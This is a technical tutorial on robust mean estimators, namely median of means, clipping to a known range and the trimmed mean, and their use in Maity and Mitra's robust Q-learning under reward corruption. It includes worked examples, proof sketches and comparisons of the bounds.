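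For a skewed reward like this one, the bucket size m trades off two errors. The median of an average of m rewards misses μ by order σ/m, because averaging removes skewness only gradually. Spoiled buckets shift the median's position among the clean ones by a share of order εm, which changes its value by about εm times σ/√m, or order εσ√m. The two errors balance at m = ε^(−2/3), which is about 22 for ε = 0.01, and the total is of order σε^(2/3). de Juan and Mazuelas prove this rate for sub-exponential distributions, whose tails fall off at least as fast as an exponential distribution's. They also show that no bucket size does better on every distribution in the class. The bias drops to order ε on symmetric distributions whose quantiles don't rise too sharply near the median, including some heavy-tailed ones such as Student's t with finite variance.

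The learner can benefit from any of this only if it knows which class its rewards belong to. If it uses buckets with on the order of 1/ε rewards each, as in the finite-variance theorem, the worst-case bias stays of order √ε even when the rewards are Gaussian.

Proof-based rules can also make the buckets too small. In their paper on temporal difference learning, Maity and Mitra use

12ε′n + (256/7) log(n/δ) buckets, with ε′ = ε + (32/(3n)) log(24/δ),

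for n independent rewards. The inflated ε′ allows for the random number of false rewards under Huber contamination. With n = 20,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the rule gives 3,927 buckets of 5 rewards each. More than half of the clean ones contain only zeros, so the learner would estimate the example reward as 0 after 20,000 observations. This does not contradict the theorem, whose error bound is proportional to σ = 3 and easily accommodates an error of 1.

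Which rewards share a bucket can matter too. Lecué and Lerasle form buckets from consecutive data, while de Juan and Mazuelas assign data at random. If a sensor fails for 100 steps in a row, the corrupted rewards fall in only five or six consecutive buckets of 20, whereas random assignment could spread them over nearly 100 buckets. An attacker who knows the buckets can spread false rewards across them under either method, so the worst-case bound is the same for both.

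### Earlier results on median of means

Maity and Mitra describe the robustness of median of means to adversarial samples as new, but that claim is too broad for independent data. In *Learning from MOM's principles* (January 2017), Lecué and Lerasle divided a data set into informative observations and outliers, and assumed nothing about the outliers. Up to constants, they bounded the squared error by the larger of the best rate without outliers and the fraction of observations that are outliers. When that fraction is ε and is the larger term, the bound on the error is of order √ε. Their setting was regression, and their estimator compared candidate functions through medians of means, so their result does not directly cover the plain median-of-means estimator of a single mean.

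Later that year, the same two authors, Lecué and Lerasle, gave a counting argument for the plain estimator in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*. They explain that outliers cannot control the median if there are at least twice as many blocks as outliers, and they explicitly allow the outliers to be adversarial. Lugosi and Mendelson mention this line of work when they survey related results, in the same paper from which Maity and Mitra take their trimmed mean.

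A narrower claim still holds. De Juan and Mazuelas point out that the earlier bounds for the plain estimator assumed a milder adversary, who cannot inspect the genuine samples and choose which to erase. Those bounds also applied only when M was below log(2/δ)/ε, which is too few samples for the corruption bias to become visible. Maity and Mitra's 2025 bound includes the √ε term explicitly and also holds for larger M, although it covers only Huber contamination. They also analyze correlated data, as a later section describes, and none of the earlier papers discussed here has a similar analysis.

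### Clipping to a known range

Sometimes the learner knows that every genuine reward lies between two numbers, a and b. It can then replace any reward below a with a, any reward above b with b, and average the results. Genuine rewards pass through unchanged. After clipping, a false reward differs from the genuine one it replaced by at most the width W = b − a. If at most εM rewards are false, the average moves by at most

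εM × W ÷ M = εW.

There is no square root. Lecué and Lerasle make a similar observation about classification, where the loss on each prediction is 0 or 1, so a small share of outliers can shift the average loss only slightly.

In the example, W = 10 and ε = 0.01, so the bias is at most 0.1. If a Huber adversary's false rewards all become 10 after clipping, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. If they all become 0, the average is 0.99. By comparison, σ√ε is 0.3, and the proved bounds are this value times a constant above 1.

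Ignoring constants, clipping's bound εW is smaller than σ√ε when W is below σ/√ε, which is ten standard deviations at ε = 0.01. The range in the example is 3.3 standard deviations wide, well below this threshold, so clipping has the better guarantee. If the learner knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1,000, clipping would allow a bias of up to 10, and the root-epsilon methods would have the better guarantee. A range that is too narrow biases the estimate even when the data are clean. Clipping at 5, for example, would halve the estimated mean.

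Maity and Mitra first state their 2024 theorem on robust Q-learning for rewards between −r̄ and r̄, with r̄ known to the learner, and obtain a corruption bias of order r̄√ε/(1−γ). Clipping rewards to the same range and averaging them gives a bias of at most 2r̄ε/(1−γ), which is smaller for every ε below 1/4 even if the constant in their bound is only 1. With that constant, the two bounds at ε = 0.01 are 0.1r̄/(1−γ) and 0.02r̄/(1−γ). Clipping is also simpler, since the learner can clip each reward as it arrives and run ordinary Q-learning without storing any history.

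When the true rewards are bounded and the bound is known, the learner should clip observed rewards to that bound. Maity and Mitra decide against a similar shortcut, ignoring rewards larger than r̄ in magnitude, because they treat heavy-tailed rewards later in the paper.

What if there is no known range? The learner could still clip at some distance B on either side of the mean, supposing for the moment that it knew roughly where the mean was. This now distorts genuine rewards as well. For any x, the excess of x over B is at most x²/(4B), because x²/(4B) − x + B = (x − 2B)²/(4B) is never negative. Cutting off a tail therefore costs at most σ²/(4B). Each false reward can do damage of up to 2B, so the total bias is at most

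σ²/(4B) + 2εB.

Reducing B limits the adversary's influence on the estimate but distorts genuine rewards more. The best choice is B = σ/√(8ε), which makes the bound on the total error σ√(2ε). The bound again grows as √ε, here because clipping distorts the mean when genuine rewards can be arbitrarily large. In practice the learner knows neither σ nor the centre, and has to estimate the cut-offs from data that the adversary has already corrupted.

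### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean of Lugosi and Mendelson does this. It takes M rewards, an assumed corruption fraction ε and a permitted failure probability δ, and works as follows.

1. Split the rewards into two halves of M/2.
2. Compute the quantile level ζ = 8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M.
3. Sort the first half. The lower cut-off is the reward at rank ζM/2 from the bottom, and the upper cut-off is the reward at rank (1−ζ)M/2.
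4. Pull every reward in the second half that lies outside the cut-offs in to the nearer one, and average the second half.

With M = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, ζ is 0.08 + 0.014 = 0.094. The cut-offs are the 472nd and 4,528th smallest of the 5,000 rewards in the first half, with ranks rounded to whole numbers.

The factor 8 in ζ limits how far false rewards can move the cut-offs. In the worst case, all εM false rewards land in the first half, where they make up a share of 2ε, which is at most ζ/4. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, with high probability, a share of at least 1.5ζ of the genuine first-half rewards lies above the true quantile at level 1−2ζ, and a share of at most 0.75ζ lies above the true quantile at level 1−ζ/2. The false rewards can change each share by at most ζ/4, so the share above the first quantile is still at least 1.25ζ and the share above the second is at most ζ. The upper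 cut-off has a share ζ of the rewards above it, so it must lie between these two quantiles. The same argument works for the lower cut-off. The logarithmic term in ζ makes the probability of these bounds high enough.

With the cut-offs in place there are three sources of error.

- Clipping distorts genuine rewards in the tails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a tail of probability p contributes at most σ√p to the mean. The tails here have probability of order ζ, so the distortion is of order σ√ζ.
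- False rewards in the second half can each shift by at most the distance between the cut-offs. Chebyshev's inequality puts each cut-off within σ√(2/ζ) of the mean on its outer side, and false rewards make up at most 2ε of this half. Since ζ is at least 8ε, the damage is at most 2ε × 2σ√(2/(8ε)) = 2σ√ε.
- The average of the second half has ordinary sampling noise, of order σ√(log(4/δ)/M).

Because ζ itself contains both ε and log(4/δ)/M, everything fits into one bound. In the form that Maity and Mitra use for Q-learning, there is a universal constant C such that, for ε below 1/16 and with probability at least 1−δ,

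|estimate − μ| ≤ Cσ ( √ε + √(log(4/δ)/M) ).

This has the same form as the bound for median of means. The limit of 1/16 comes from the cut-offs: at ε = 1/16 the level ζ exceeds 1/2, and the lower cut-off would pass the upper one. (De Juan and Mazuelas credit the trimmed mean with a tolerance of 0.13, but this formula cannot support that much.)

The trimmed mean adapts better than median of means to rewards with light tails. Lugosi and Mendelson's sharper bound depends on how much the rewards' tails contribute to the mean, and lighter tails contribute less. For sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the bias improves to order σε√log(1/ε) without any change to the procedure. For sub-exponential rewards, it is of order σε log(1/ε), compared with σε^(2/3) for the best version of median of means. Ignoring constants, these last two rates are both 0.046σ at ε = 0.01,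 so the trimmed mean has an advantage only at lower corruption. At ε = 0.0001, its rate is 0.0009σ, compared with 0.0022σ for median of means.

#### Why two halves?

The cut-offs are computed from one half of the rewards and the average from the other, because otherwise the clipped values would depend on one another through the cut-offs, and standard bounds for sums of independent variables would not apply directly. Whether the cut-offs lie between fixed quantiles of the true distribution depends on the genuine rewards in the first half. When they do, the clipped average of the genuine second-half rewards lies between two averages that use those fixed quantiles as cut-offs. Both are averages of independent, bounded variables with variance at most σ², so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. The second item in the list above then accounts for the few false rewards.

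The drawback of splitting is that only half of the data goes into the average. Splitting may be more a convenience for the proof than a necessity. Lugosi and Mendelson report that Oliveira and Orenstein had already proved the optimal statistical error for the classical, unsplit trimmed mean on heavy-tailed data without corruption.

#### Clipping or discarding?

Descriptions of the trimmed mean differ in how they treat extreme samples. The classical version discards the largest and smallest samples and averages the rest. Lugosi and Mendelson's version instead clips them to the cut-offs, as does Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm. However, the main text of Maity and Mitra's paper on asynchronous Q-learning describes averaging only the samples within the quantiles, although it cites Lugosi and Mendelson. Clipping is the better choice for an implementation because Lugosi and Mendelson proved the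 bound for that version.

Clipping and discarding give noticeably different estimates when rewards are skewed. Suppose genuine rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the cut-offs sit at the 8th and 92nd percentiles, where ε = 0.01 puts them with plenty of data. Clipping gives 0.92 on average and discarding gives 0.85. Clipping is closer to the true mean because it counts the largest rewards at the upper cut-off instead of removing them.

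#### Huber contamination

Under Huber contamination, the number of false rewards has no strict cap, so the learner has to run the estimator with a corruption fraction larger than ε. It can use (3/2)ε′ from the previous section's bound, where ε′ exceeds ε by an amount that shrinks as M grows. That bound fails with probability at most δ/2, so the estimator itself can be allowed to fail with probability δ/2. Halving δ changes log(4/δ) to log(8/δ), which appears in Maity and Mitra's theorem for the Huber version along with the same √ε as before.

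At M = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the inflated fraction is 0.025 and ζ rises from 0.094 to 0.21, so the estimator clips more than a fifth of the rewards at each end.

#### The rare payoff again

The example reward is 10 a tenth of the time, so the upper cut-off is 10 only if ζ is below about 0.1. If it is, and the learner has plenty of data, the cut-offs are 0 and 10, which match the reward's range even though the learner wasn't given it. The trimmed mean's estimate then lies between 0.99 and 1.09 under Huber contamination, as with clipping to the known range.

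If ζ is larger, both cut-offs are 0 and so is the estimate. With ε = δ = 0.01 and the original formula, the estimate is typically 0 until M reaches about 7,200, because the logarithmic term is too large for smaller M. With the inflated fraction of the Huber version, this happens at any M, since 8 × 0.015 = 0.12 is already too large. A learner that assumes ε = 0.02 also gets 0. These results are consistent with the theory, since even with 100,000 rewards and ζ = 0.081, Lugosi and Mendelson's explicit error bound of 10σ√ζ is 8.6, while the mean is 1.

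So an optimal rate guarantees little about a rare reward at practical corruption levels. The constants in ζ come from the proof, and a practitioner could trim less and give up the formal guarantee. Even then, any method that ignores the top few percent of the data for safety will also ignore payoffs that occur only a few percent of the time.

### Which estimator to use

Neither median of means nor the trimmed mean needs σ, although the complete Q-learning algorithm may need it for its threshold. Both estimators need ε, but an upper bound is enough, as Lugosi and Mendelson note for the trimmed mean. The upper bound then replaces the true ε in the guarantee, so a fourfold overestimate doubles the corruption bias.

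Underestimating ε is more dangerous, and how dangerous depends on the constants. Suppose the learner assumes ε = 0.01. With enough data, De Juan and Mazuelas's rule for c = 2.5 gives buckets of 40, and under Huber contamination more than half of these contain a false reward once the true fraction passes 1.7 percent. The trimmed mean with ζ = 0.08 tolerates nearly 8 percent false rewards, because up to that point its cut-offs are still genuine rewards. Maity and Mitra's rule, which tends towards buckets of 8, also tolerates about 8 percent. The same wide margins removed the rare payoff from the estimate.

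When the rewards have a known and reasonably tight range, the learner should therefore clip to it. If there is good reason to think the rewards are symmetric, the median is simple and hard to improve on. For heavy-tailed rewards with no known range, the trimmed mean is the natural default because it adjusts to lighter tails without retuning. Median of means is preferable when payoffs are rare and their approximate frequency is known, because the buckets can then be made large enough to usually include one. At ε = 0.02, for instance, median of means with buckets of 10 still returns 1 for the example reward, while the trimmed mean returns 0.

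The last column of the table gives the range of estimates that a Huber adversary with ε = 0.01 can produce for the example reward when data are plentiful. The true value is 1.

| Estimator | Corruption it tolerates | Corruption bias | What the learner must know | Example reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | None | Unlimited | Nothing | Any value |
| Median | Below 1/2 | Up to order σ for skewed rewards, even as ε goes to 0; order εσ for Gaussian ones | Nothing | 0 |
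| Clipping to a known range of width W | Any fraction, but useful only for small ε | At most εW | The range | 0.99 to 1.09 |
| Median of means | Up to 0.4 in de Juan and Mazuelas's theorem | Order σ√ε; σε^(2/3) for sub-exponential rewards with retuned buckets | Upper bound on ε, and δ | 0.5 to 1 (buckets of 20) |
| Trimmed mean | Below 1/16 | Order σ√ε; σε√log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian rewards | Upper bound on ε, and δ | 0.99 to 1.09 (ζ = 0.08); 0 (ζ = 0.12) |

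## Build the robust update when every pair is sampled at each step

Maity and Mitra (2024) use a robust estimate of the mean reward in the Bellman update for synchronous sampling. The strong adversary described earlier can falsify up to a fraction ε of the first t rounds, for every t. The algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with two additions, a trimmed mean of each pair's past rewards and a limit on the size of that mean.

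### The algorithm line by line

The learner starts with a table Q₀, a step size α, a corruption fraction ε, a permitted failure probability δ and a number of rounds T. It has to fix T in advance, because other settings depend on it. In round t it does the following for each pair (s, a):

1. Draw a next state s′ from the simulator and observe a reward y, which may be false.
2. Add y to the pair's list, which holds every reward since round 0.
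3. Compute the trimmed mean of the whole list, using the corruption fraction ε and the failure probability δ₁ = δ/(2SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
4. If the result is larger in size than a threshold Gₜ, replace it with Gₜ or −Gₜ, keeping its sign. Call the outcome r̂.
5. Set Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1−α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [ r̂ + γ max over a′ of Qₜ(s′, a′) ].

The bracket in step 5 is the robust empirical Bellman operator, which differs from the ordinary one only in its reward term. The next state is a single fresh sample, which the learner uses once and discards. All updates in a round use the old table Qₜ, so the order of the pairs doesn't matter.

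Ordinary Q-learning gives the newest reward a weight of α when it updates the corresponding entry. Here, the newest reward is one of M rewards passed to the estimator. It has a weight of 2/M if it is in the half that the estimator averages, and otherwise it can only move a cut-off.

The failure probability δ₁ is small because the learner computes SAT estimates during the run and all of them have to be good. Dividing δ/2 equally among them keeps the chance of any failure below δ/2. For the forager, with four pairs, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, δ₁ is about one in eight million. Because δ₁ enters the error only through the square root of a logarithm, the statistical error is only about 70 percent larger than for a single estimate at δ = 0.01.

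The storage cost is more noticeable. By the end the forager has stored 40,000 rewards to maintain a table of four numbers.

### Five updates by hand

This example updates the pair "poor, move", whose correct value is 7.5 with γ = 0.8. The recorded rewards for moving are noisy, taking the values −1, 0 and 1 with mean 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the other three entries stay at their correct values, so the rich site is worth 10, and α = 0.1.

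The learner already has 100 genuine rewards for this pair. The trimmed mean uses 50 of them to set the cut-offs and averages the other 50, which add up to 0. New rewards alternate between the two halves, starting with the half that sets the cut-offs. With ε = 0.01, the learner trims at 8ε = 0.08 and leaves out the logarithmic term, which would be far too large for such a short history. We assume this puts the cut-offs at −1 and 1 throughout. The second new reward is false.

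| Round | Observed reward | Next site | Robust estimate | Entry in ordinary Q-learning | Entry in robust Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 1 | Rich | 0 | 7.65 | 7.55 |
| 2 | 1,000 (false) | Rich | 0.02 | 107.69 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 0 | Poor | 0.02 | 105.53 | 7.45 |
| 4 | −1 | Rich | 0 | 95.68 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 0 | Rich | 0 | 86.91 | 7.55 |

In round 2 the ordinary learner computes 0.9 × 7.65 + 0.1 × (1,000 + 0.8 × 10) = 107.69. The robust learner clips the false reward to 1 and averages it with 50 others, which gives 1/51, or about 0.02. Its new entry is 0.9 × 7.55 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 8) = 7.60. A false reward of a billion would have produced the same entry. If the false reward had landed in the half that sets the cut-offs, it would have moved the upper cut-off by one rank, and the reward estimate would have stayed at 0.

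By bad luck, the move fails in round 3, so the ordinary learner's update uses the value of the poor site, which is now the inflated entry itself. On average, a round with a genuine reward removes about 8 percent of the excess, so the entry needs roughly 80 more rounds to return to within 0.1 of the correct value. At ε = 0.01, false rewards can arrive about every 100 rounds.

The robust entry still fluctuates between 7.45 and 7.60. Nearly all of this variation comes from the random next state, since some moves succeed and others fail. A better reward estimate would not reduce this noise. Only a smaller step size does, so the theorem uses a step much smaller than 0.1.

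### Why limit an estimate that is already robust?

The threshold did nothing in the example, so it is fair to ask why it is there. Maity and Mitra give two reasons. The guarantee for the trimmed mean requires a minimum number of rewards,

T_lim = 2 log(4/δ₁), rounded up,

which is 35 for the forager. And even with enough rewards, the guarantee can fail with probability δ₁, in which case it places no limit on the estimate. This is a problem for the proof, which needs a bound on the table that holds with certainty, for reasons that will become clear when we get to the next-state noise.

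The threshold has one form for the early rounds and one for the late ones. Let r̄ be a known bound on the size of every genuine reward, and let C be the constant in the error bound for the trimmed mean. Then

Gₜ = 2r̄ for t ≤ T_lim,

Gₜ = C r̄ ( √(log(4/δ₁)/t) + √ε ) + r̄ for t > T_lim.

The late formula adds the guaranteed error of the estimate to r̄, the largest possible size of the true mean, so whenever the guarantee holds, the estimate is within the threshold and step 4 leaves it unchanged. In their later paper on asynchronous Q-learning, Maity and Mitra state that C = 20√3, about 34.6, is large enough for the trimmed mean. With this C, the forager's threshold at ε = 0.01 is 2r̄ up to round 35, jumps to 28.5r̄ in round 36, and declines to 5.9r̄ by round 10,000. After round 35 it never falls below 4.5r̄, so step 4 then changes only estimates that are very wrong.

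The early phase ends too soon, because 35 rewards satisfy the stated condition on δ₁ but are too few to compute the estimator. The estimator's cut-offs are in the right order only if the trimming level of Lugosi and Mendelson, 8ε + 24 log(4/δ₁)/M, is below 1/2, which takes 988 rewards for the forager. With fewer than about 450, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of rewards in the half. An implementer can fix this by extending the early phase until the cut-offs are in order and using any estimate, such as 0, in the meantime. The forager's early phase then becomes about 28 times as long. This worsens the constants in the theorem but not the rate, provided ε is not too close to 1/16.

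Once the cut-offs are in order, the threshold never takes effect in the setting of the 2024 theorem. At most εM rewards are false, and more than εM lie at or beyond each cut-off, so there are genuine rewards on both sides of it. Both cut-offs, and therefore the average, are certain to lie between −r̄ and r̄. The threshold becomes useful when genuine rewards are unbounded, or under Huber contamination, where rewards are corrupted at random and there can by chance be more false ones than the estimator allows for.

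The learner could also use the simpler threshold Gₜ = r̄ in every round. The true mean R(s, a) lies between −r̄ and r̄, so clipping an estimate outside this interval to the nearer endpoint brings it closer to R(s, a). The proof below would still work, and its bound on the table would be about 100 times smaller. The wider threshold matters more in the later asynchronous algorithm, which replaces an extreme estimate with 0 instead of clipping it, so a tight threshold could discard good estimates.

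### The proof

#### The error recursion

As in the background section, the update can be written as

Qₜ₊₁ = (1−α) Qₜ + α ( TQₜ + Eₜ + Dₜ ),

where T in front of a table is the Bellman optimality operator. Eₜ is the reward error, r̂ − R(s, a) for each pair. Dₜ is the next-state error: γ times the difference between the value of the sampled next state and the average value over all possible next states. Subtracting Q* = TQ* and applying the equation repeatedly gives

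Qₜ₊₁ − Q* = (1−α)ᵗ⁺¹ (Q₀ − Q*) + Σₖ α(1−α)ᵗ⁻ᵏ [ (TQₖ − TQ*) + Eₖ + Dₖ ],

with k running from 0 to t. The weights α(1−α)ᵗ⁻ᵏ add up to less than 1 and favour recent rounds.

Let dₜ be the largest error in the table, ‖Qₜ − Q*‖. By contraction, ‖TQₖ − TQ*‖ is at most γdₖ, and so

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1−α)ᵗ⁺¹ d₀ + γ Σₖ α(1−α)ᵗ⁻ᵏ dₖ + Nₜ + Bₜ,

where Nₜ is the largest entry, in absolute value, of the weighted sum of next-state errors, and Bₜ is the same for the reward errors. What remains is to bound Nₜ and Bₜ, which takes two quite different arguments.

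#### Next-state noise

The next-state error Dₖ has mean zero given everything before round k, because the simulator draws the next state independently of the table Qₖ. The adversary cannot change this, even if it sees the next state before choosing a false reward, because that reward affects only Qₖ₊₁ and later tables.

A sequence of random steps that each have mean zero given the past is called a martingale difference sequence, and its positive and negative steps tend to cancel. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality measures how well they do. If step i can never exceed cᵢ in size, then the sum exceeds λ in size with probability at most

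2 exp( −λ² / (2 Σ cᵢ²) ).

The proof needs the threshold because the inequality requires that each error never exceed its bound cᵢ. The size of a next-state error depends on the table's entries, which contain all the earlier reward estimates, so a single unbounded estimate would leave the inequality without a valid cᵢ.

With the threshold, a short induction provides one. The late formula is at most 3Cr̄, and so is the early one, so r̂ never exceeds 3Cr̄ in size. Suppose that Q₀ = 0 and that no entry of Qₜ exceeds K = 3Cr̄/(1−γ). Then no entry of Qₜ₊₁ exceeds

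(1−α)K + α(3Cr̄ + γK) = K.

Each next-state error is therefore at most 2γK = 6Cγr̄/(1−γ), which we call Δ. In the weighted sum, the step from round k is at most α(1−α)ᵗ⁻ᵏΔ. The squares of these limits add up to at most αΔ². Applying the inequality to every pair and round, with a total failure probability of δ/2, gives

Nₜ ≤ Δ √( 2α log(4SAT/δ) ) for all t.

Without cancellation, the sum could be as large as Δ. Cancellation multiplies this bound by about √α, which shrinks as the learner takes smaller steps.

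#### Reward error

Reward errors do not cancel like this, because the estimates in rounds 5,000 and 5,001 come from almost the same list. If one is too high, the other probably is too. The adversary can also push all the estimates in the same direction. The proof therefore adds up the absolute values of the errors and relies on each one being small.

In the early phase, r̂ is at most 2r̄ and the true mean is at most r̄, so each error is at most 3r̄. This phase contributes at most 3αr̄T_lim in total.

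In the late phase, the trimmed-mean guarantee holds for all pairs and rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ/2. (Capping the share of false rounds for every t ensures that each list satisfies the estimator's assumptions.) The threshold then does nothing, and the error in round k is at most

C r̄ ( √(log(4/δ₁)/k) + √ε ).

The two terms behave differently when summed. The first shrinks with k, and since the sum of 1/√k up to T is at most 2√T, it contributes at most 2αCr̄√(T log(4/δ₁)). The second is the same in every round. Its weights add up to at most 1, so it contributes Cr̄√ε, whatever the step size. Together with the early rounds,

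Bₜ ≤ 8αCr̄ √( T log(8SAT/δ) ) + Cr̄√ε.

The bound on the first term is looser than necessary because it ignores that old errors fade. With the theorem's step size, an entry mostly reflects the last 1/α rounds, or about 217 of 10,000 for the forager. In those rounds, the reward estimates use nearly the full history, so their statistical error is of order √(log(4/δ₁)/T). An ordinary learner averages its reward noise over only those 217 rounds, so pooling past rewards reduces that noise even when none of them are corrupted.

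#### Putting the parts together

Let W be the sum of the bounds on Nₜ and Bₜ. Both hold with probability at least 1−δ, and in that case

dₜ ≤ (1 − α(1−γ))ᵗ d₀ + W/(1−γ).

The proof is by induction. We insert this claim for each dₖ in the recursion. The terms with d₀ form a geometric sum that equals (1 − α(1−γ))ᵗ⁺¹ d₀. The terms with W add up to at most γW/(1−γ) + W, which is W/(1−γ) again.

Finally, we set α = log T/((1−γ)T). After T rounds, the factor in front of d₀ is at most exp(−log T) = 1/T, so little of the starting error remains. A smaller step would reduce the next-state noise further but leave more of the starting error.

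### The bound and its factors of 1/(1−γ)

The theorem requires ε below 1/16. With probability at least 1−δ, the final table satisfies

‖Q_T − Q*‖ ≤ d₀/T + O( [r̄/(1−γ)^(5/2)] × [log T/√T] × √log(SAT/δ) + r̄√ε/(1−γ) ).

The O hides constants. The first two terms disappear as T grows, but the last, the corruption bias, remains. In slides from 2026, Maity and Mitra stress that the final error depends on the fraction of false rewards but not on their size, a property ordinary Q-learning lacks.

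The powers of 1/(1−γ) have three origins:

| Part of the error | Range of values in the table | Step size | Accumulation through the Bellman update | Total power of 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state noise | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/2 |
| Statistical error of the reward estimates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corruption bias | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Next-state noise is proportional to the values in the table, which can be as large as a constant times r̄/(1−γ). It also contains √α, and α has a factor 1/(1−γ). The paper's crude bound on the statistical error of the rewards contains α itself, although the sharper argument above would remove that factor. The final step, from W to W/(1−γ), divides all three parts by 1−γ. For the corruption bias, this gives the familiar bound b/(1−γ), with b = Cr̄√ε.

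Maity and Mitra point out that without corruption their rate matches earlier analyses of ordinary Q-learning by Martin Wainwright and by Guannan Qu and Adam Wierman. Maity and Mitra's error bound is of order 1/((1−γ)^(5/2)√T), so the number of rounds needed to reach a given error grows as 1/(1−γ)⁵. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, by Gen Li and colleagues, tightens this to 1/(1−γ)⁴ for ordinary Q-learning, which is smaller by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. The gap may well come from the proof rather than the robust update, since the fifth power arises in the next-state noise, which the two algorithms share.

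The abstract of the 2024 paper describes the corruption term as order ε, but the theorem it proves gives √ε, as does its list of contributions. At ε = 0.01, √ε is ten times as large as ε. Clipping each reward to a known range achieves order ε, as the previous section explained, but this algorithm does not clip in that way. A later section discusses whether any method can avoid √ε for heavy-tailed rewards.

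The theorem's constants are large. A table of zeros already has an error of at most r̄/(1−γ). With C = 20√3, the corruption term alone is smaller than this only if ε is below 1/1,200. For the forager with T = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the proof's explicit expression comes to about 4,300r̄, although no true value exceeds 5r̄. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but gives almost no information about its size in a run like this one. The five updates worked by hand suggest that the algorithm's error can be far smaller than the bound.

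### Rewards without a bound

So far, every genuine reward has been at most r̄ in size. In Section 6 of the 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra drop this assumption. Genuine rewards can be arbitrarily large, as long as each pair's mean reward is at most B in size, with B at least 1, and its variance is at most σ². The means must still be bounded because otherwise the action values might be infinite.

The only change to the algorithm is to redefine r̄ as the larger of B and σ. The proof used only two facts about the old r̄: no mean reward exceeds it in absolute value, and no variance exceeds its square. Both are also true of the new r̄, so the bound still holds with r̄ redefined. It also holds at ε = 0, so it covers heavy-tailed rewards with no corruption.

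The learner must know B and σ, or upper bounds on them. A constant threshold at B would remove the need for σ, because the true mean lies between −B and B, so clipping the estimate to that interval never increases its error.

With this new meaning of r̄, a learner can no longer ignore rewards above r̄. In the earlier example, where the reward is 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, σ is 3. If B is at most 3, r̄ is also 3, and a learner that ignored rewards above r̄ would discard every reward of 10.

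In a short run, though, the robust learner does no better on this reward. With ε = δ = 0.01, the trimmed mean typically returns 0 for it until about 7,200 rewards have arrived. With the much smaller δ₁, that threshold rises to around 22,000 rounds for a problem with four pairs. So in a run of 10,000 rounds with the proof's constants, the learner would typically value this reward at 0 throughout, even if the adversary corrupted nothing.

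## Adapt the update to one stream of unevenly visited, correlated data

The algorithm in the previous section receives a new reward for every state-action pair in every round, so its lists of past rewards all have the same length. A learner that follows a single stream of experience receives one reward per step, for the pair it has just visited. Its lists grow at different, random rates, and its next state depends on its current one. Maity and Mitra adapt the robust update to such a stream in their Robust Async-Q algorithm, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

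### Short lists and random counts

After 10,000 steps, the forager that stays put nine times in ten has on average 5,143 rewards for "poor, stay" but only 429 for "rich, move". If the rewards are equally noisy, the estimate for "rich, move" has about 3.5 times the statistical error of the estimate for "poor, stay". Bootstrapping spreads errors from one entry to the rest of the table, so the rarest pair can limit the accuracy of all the others.

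The lengths of the lists are also random. If the forager's steps were independent, it would have a 1.3 percent chance of reaching step 100 without any reward for "rich, move". The guarantee for the trimmed mean applies to a fixed number of rewards, so the proof needs an extra argument to use it here.

Maity and Mitra postpone the separate problem of dependence between steps. They first assume that each step draws its state independently from the stream's long-run distribution, as if the forager could turn up at either site regardless of where it just was. The behaviour policy must try every action in every state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The stream must also not move through the states in a fixed cycle, which is guaranteed if at least one state can follow itself. The corruption follows the Huber model, because an adversary who could choose which steps to corrupt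 could corrupt every reward for a rarely visited state-action pair.

### Robust Async-Q step by step

The learner needs a step size α, the corruption fraction ε or an upper bound on it, a permitted failure probability δ, the number of steps T, and the minimum visitation probability λ_min. It also needs two bounds on the genuine rewards, both at least 1. R̄ bounds the absolute value of every mean reward, and σ̄ bounds every standard deviation. σ̃ denotes the larger of R̄ and σ̄. The learner starts with a table of zeros and an empty list for each pair. At step t, it does the following.

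1. Observe the current pair (s, a), the next state s′ and a reward y, which may be false.
2. Add y to the list for (s, a).
3. Compute the trimmed mean of that list, in the version for Huber contamination, with failure probability δ₁ = δ/(4T).
4. If the result is larger in size than a threshold Gₜ, replace it with 0. Call the outcome r̂.
5. Set Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1−α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [ r̂ + γ max over a′ of Qₜ(s′, a′) ], and leave every other entry as it was.

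The learner computes one estimate per step instead of one per state-action pair, so δ₁ no longer contains the number of states S or the number of actions A. For the same reason, the lists hold T rewards in total instead of SAT.

The threshold depends on a waiting period, or burn-in, of

T̄ = (104/(3λ_min)) × log(8SAT/δ₁) steps, rounded up.

It is then

Gₜ = 0 for t ≤ T̄,

Gₜ = C σ̄ ( √(4 log(8/δ₁)/(3λ_min t)) + √ε ) + σ̃ for t > T̄,

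where C is the constant in the error bound for the trimmed mean. During the burn-in, a threshold of 0 rejects every estimate. Since the table starts at zero, each update then combines zeros with zeros and the table does not change. The learner only collects rewards, and when the first real update comes, every pair should have a long list behind it.

For the forager with δ = 0.01 and T = 100,000, the two behaviour policies give these values:

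| | Tosses a fair coin | Stays nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| λ_min | 3/14 | 3/70 |
| Burn-in T̄ | 5,256 steps | 26,276 steps |
| Average number of rewards for the rarest pair by the end | 21,429 | 4,286 |

After the burn-in, the threshold shrinks as the lists grow, so the conference summary by Maity and Mitra calls it a self-shrinking "safety zone". Suppose the forager tosses a fair coin, with ε = 0.01, σ̄ = 1, R̄ = 2 and C = 100, roughly the value that the Huber version requires. The threshold falls from about 27 just after the burn-in to 15.5 at step 100,000, and never falls below 12. No mean reward exceeds 2, so an estimate exceeds the threshold only when the estimator fails badly.

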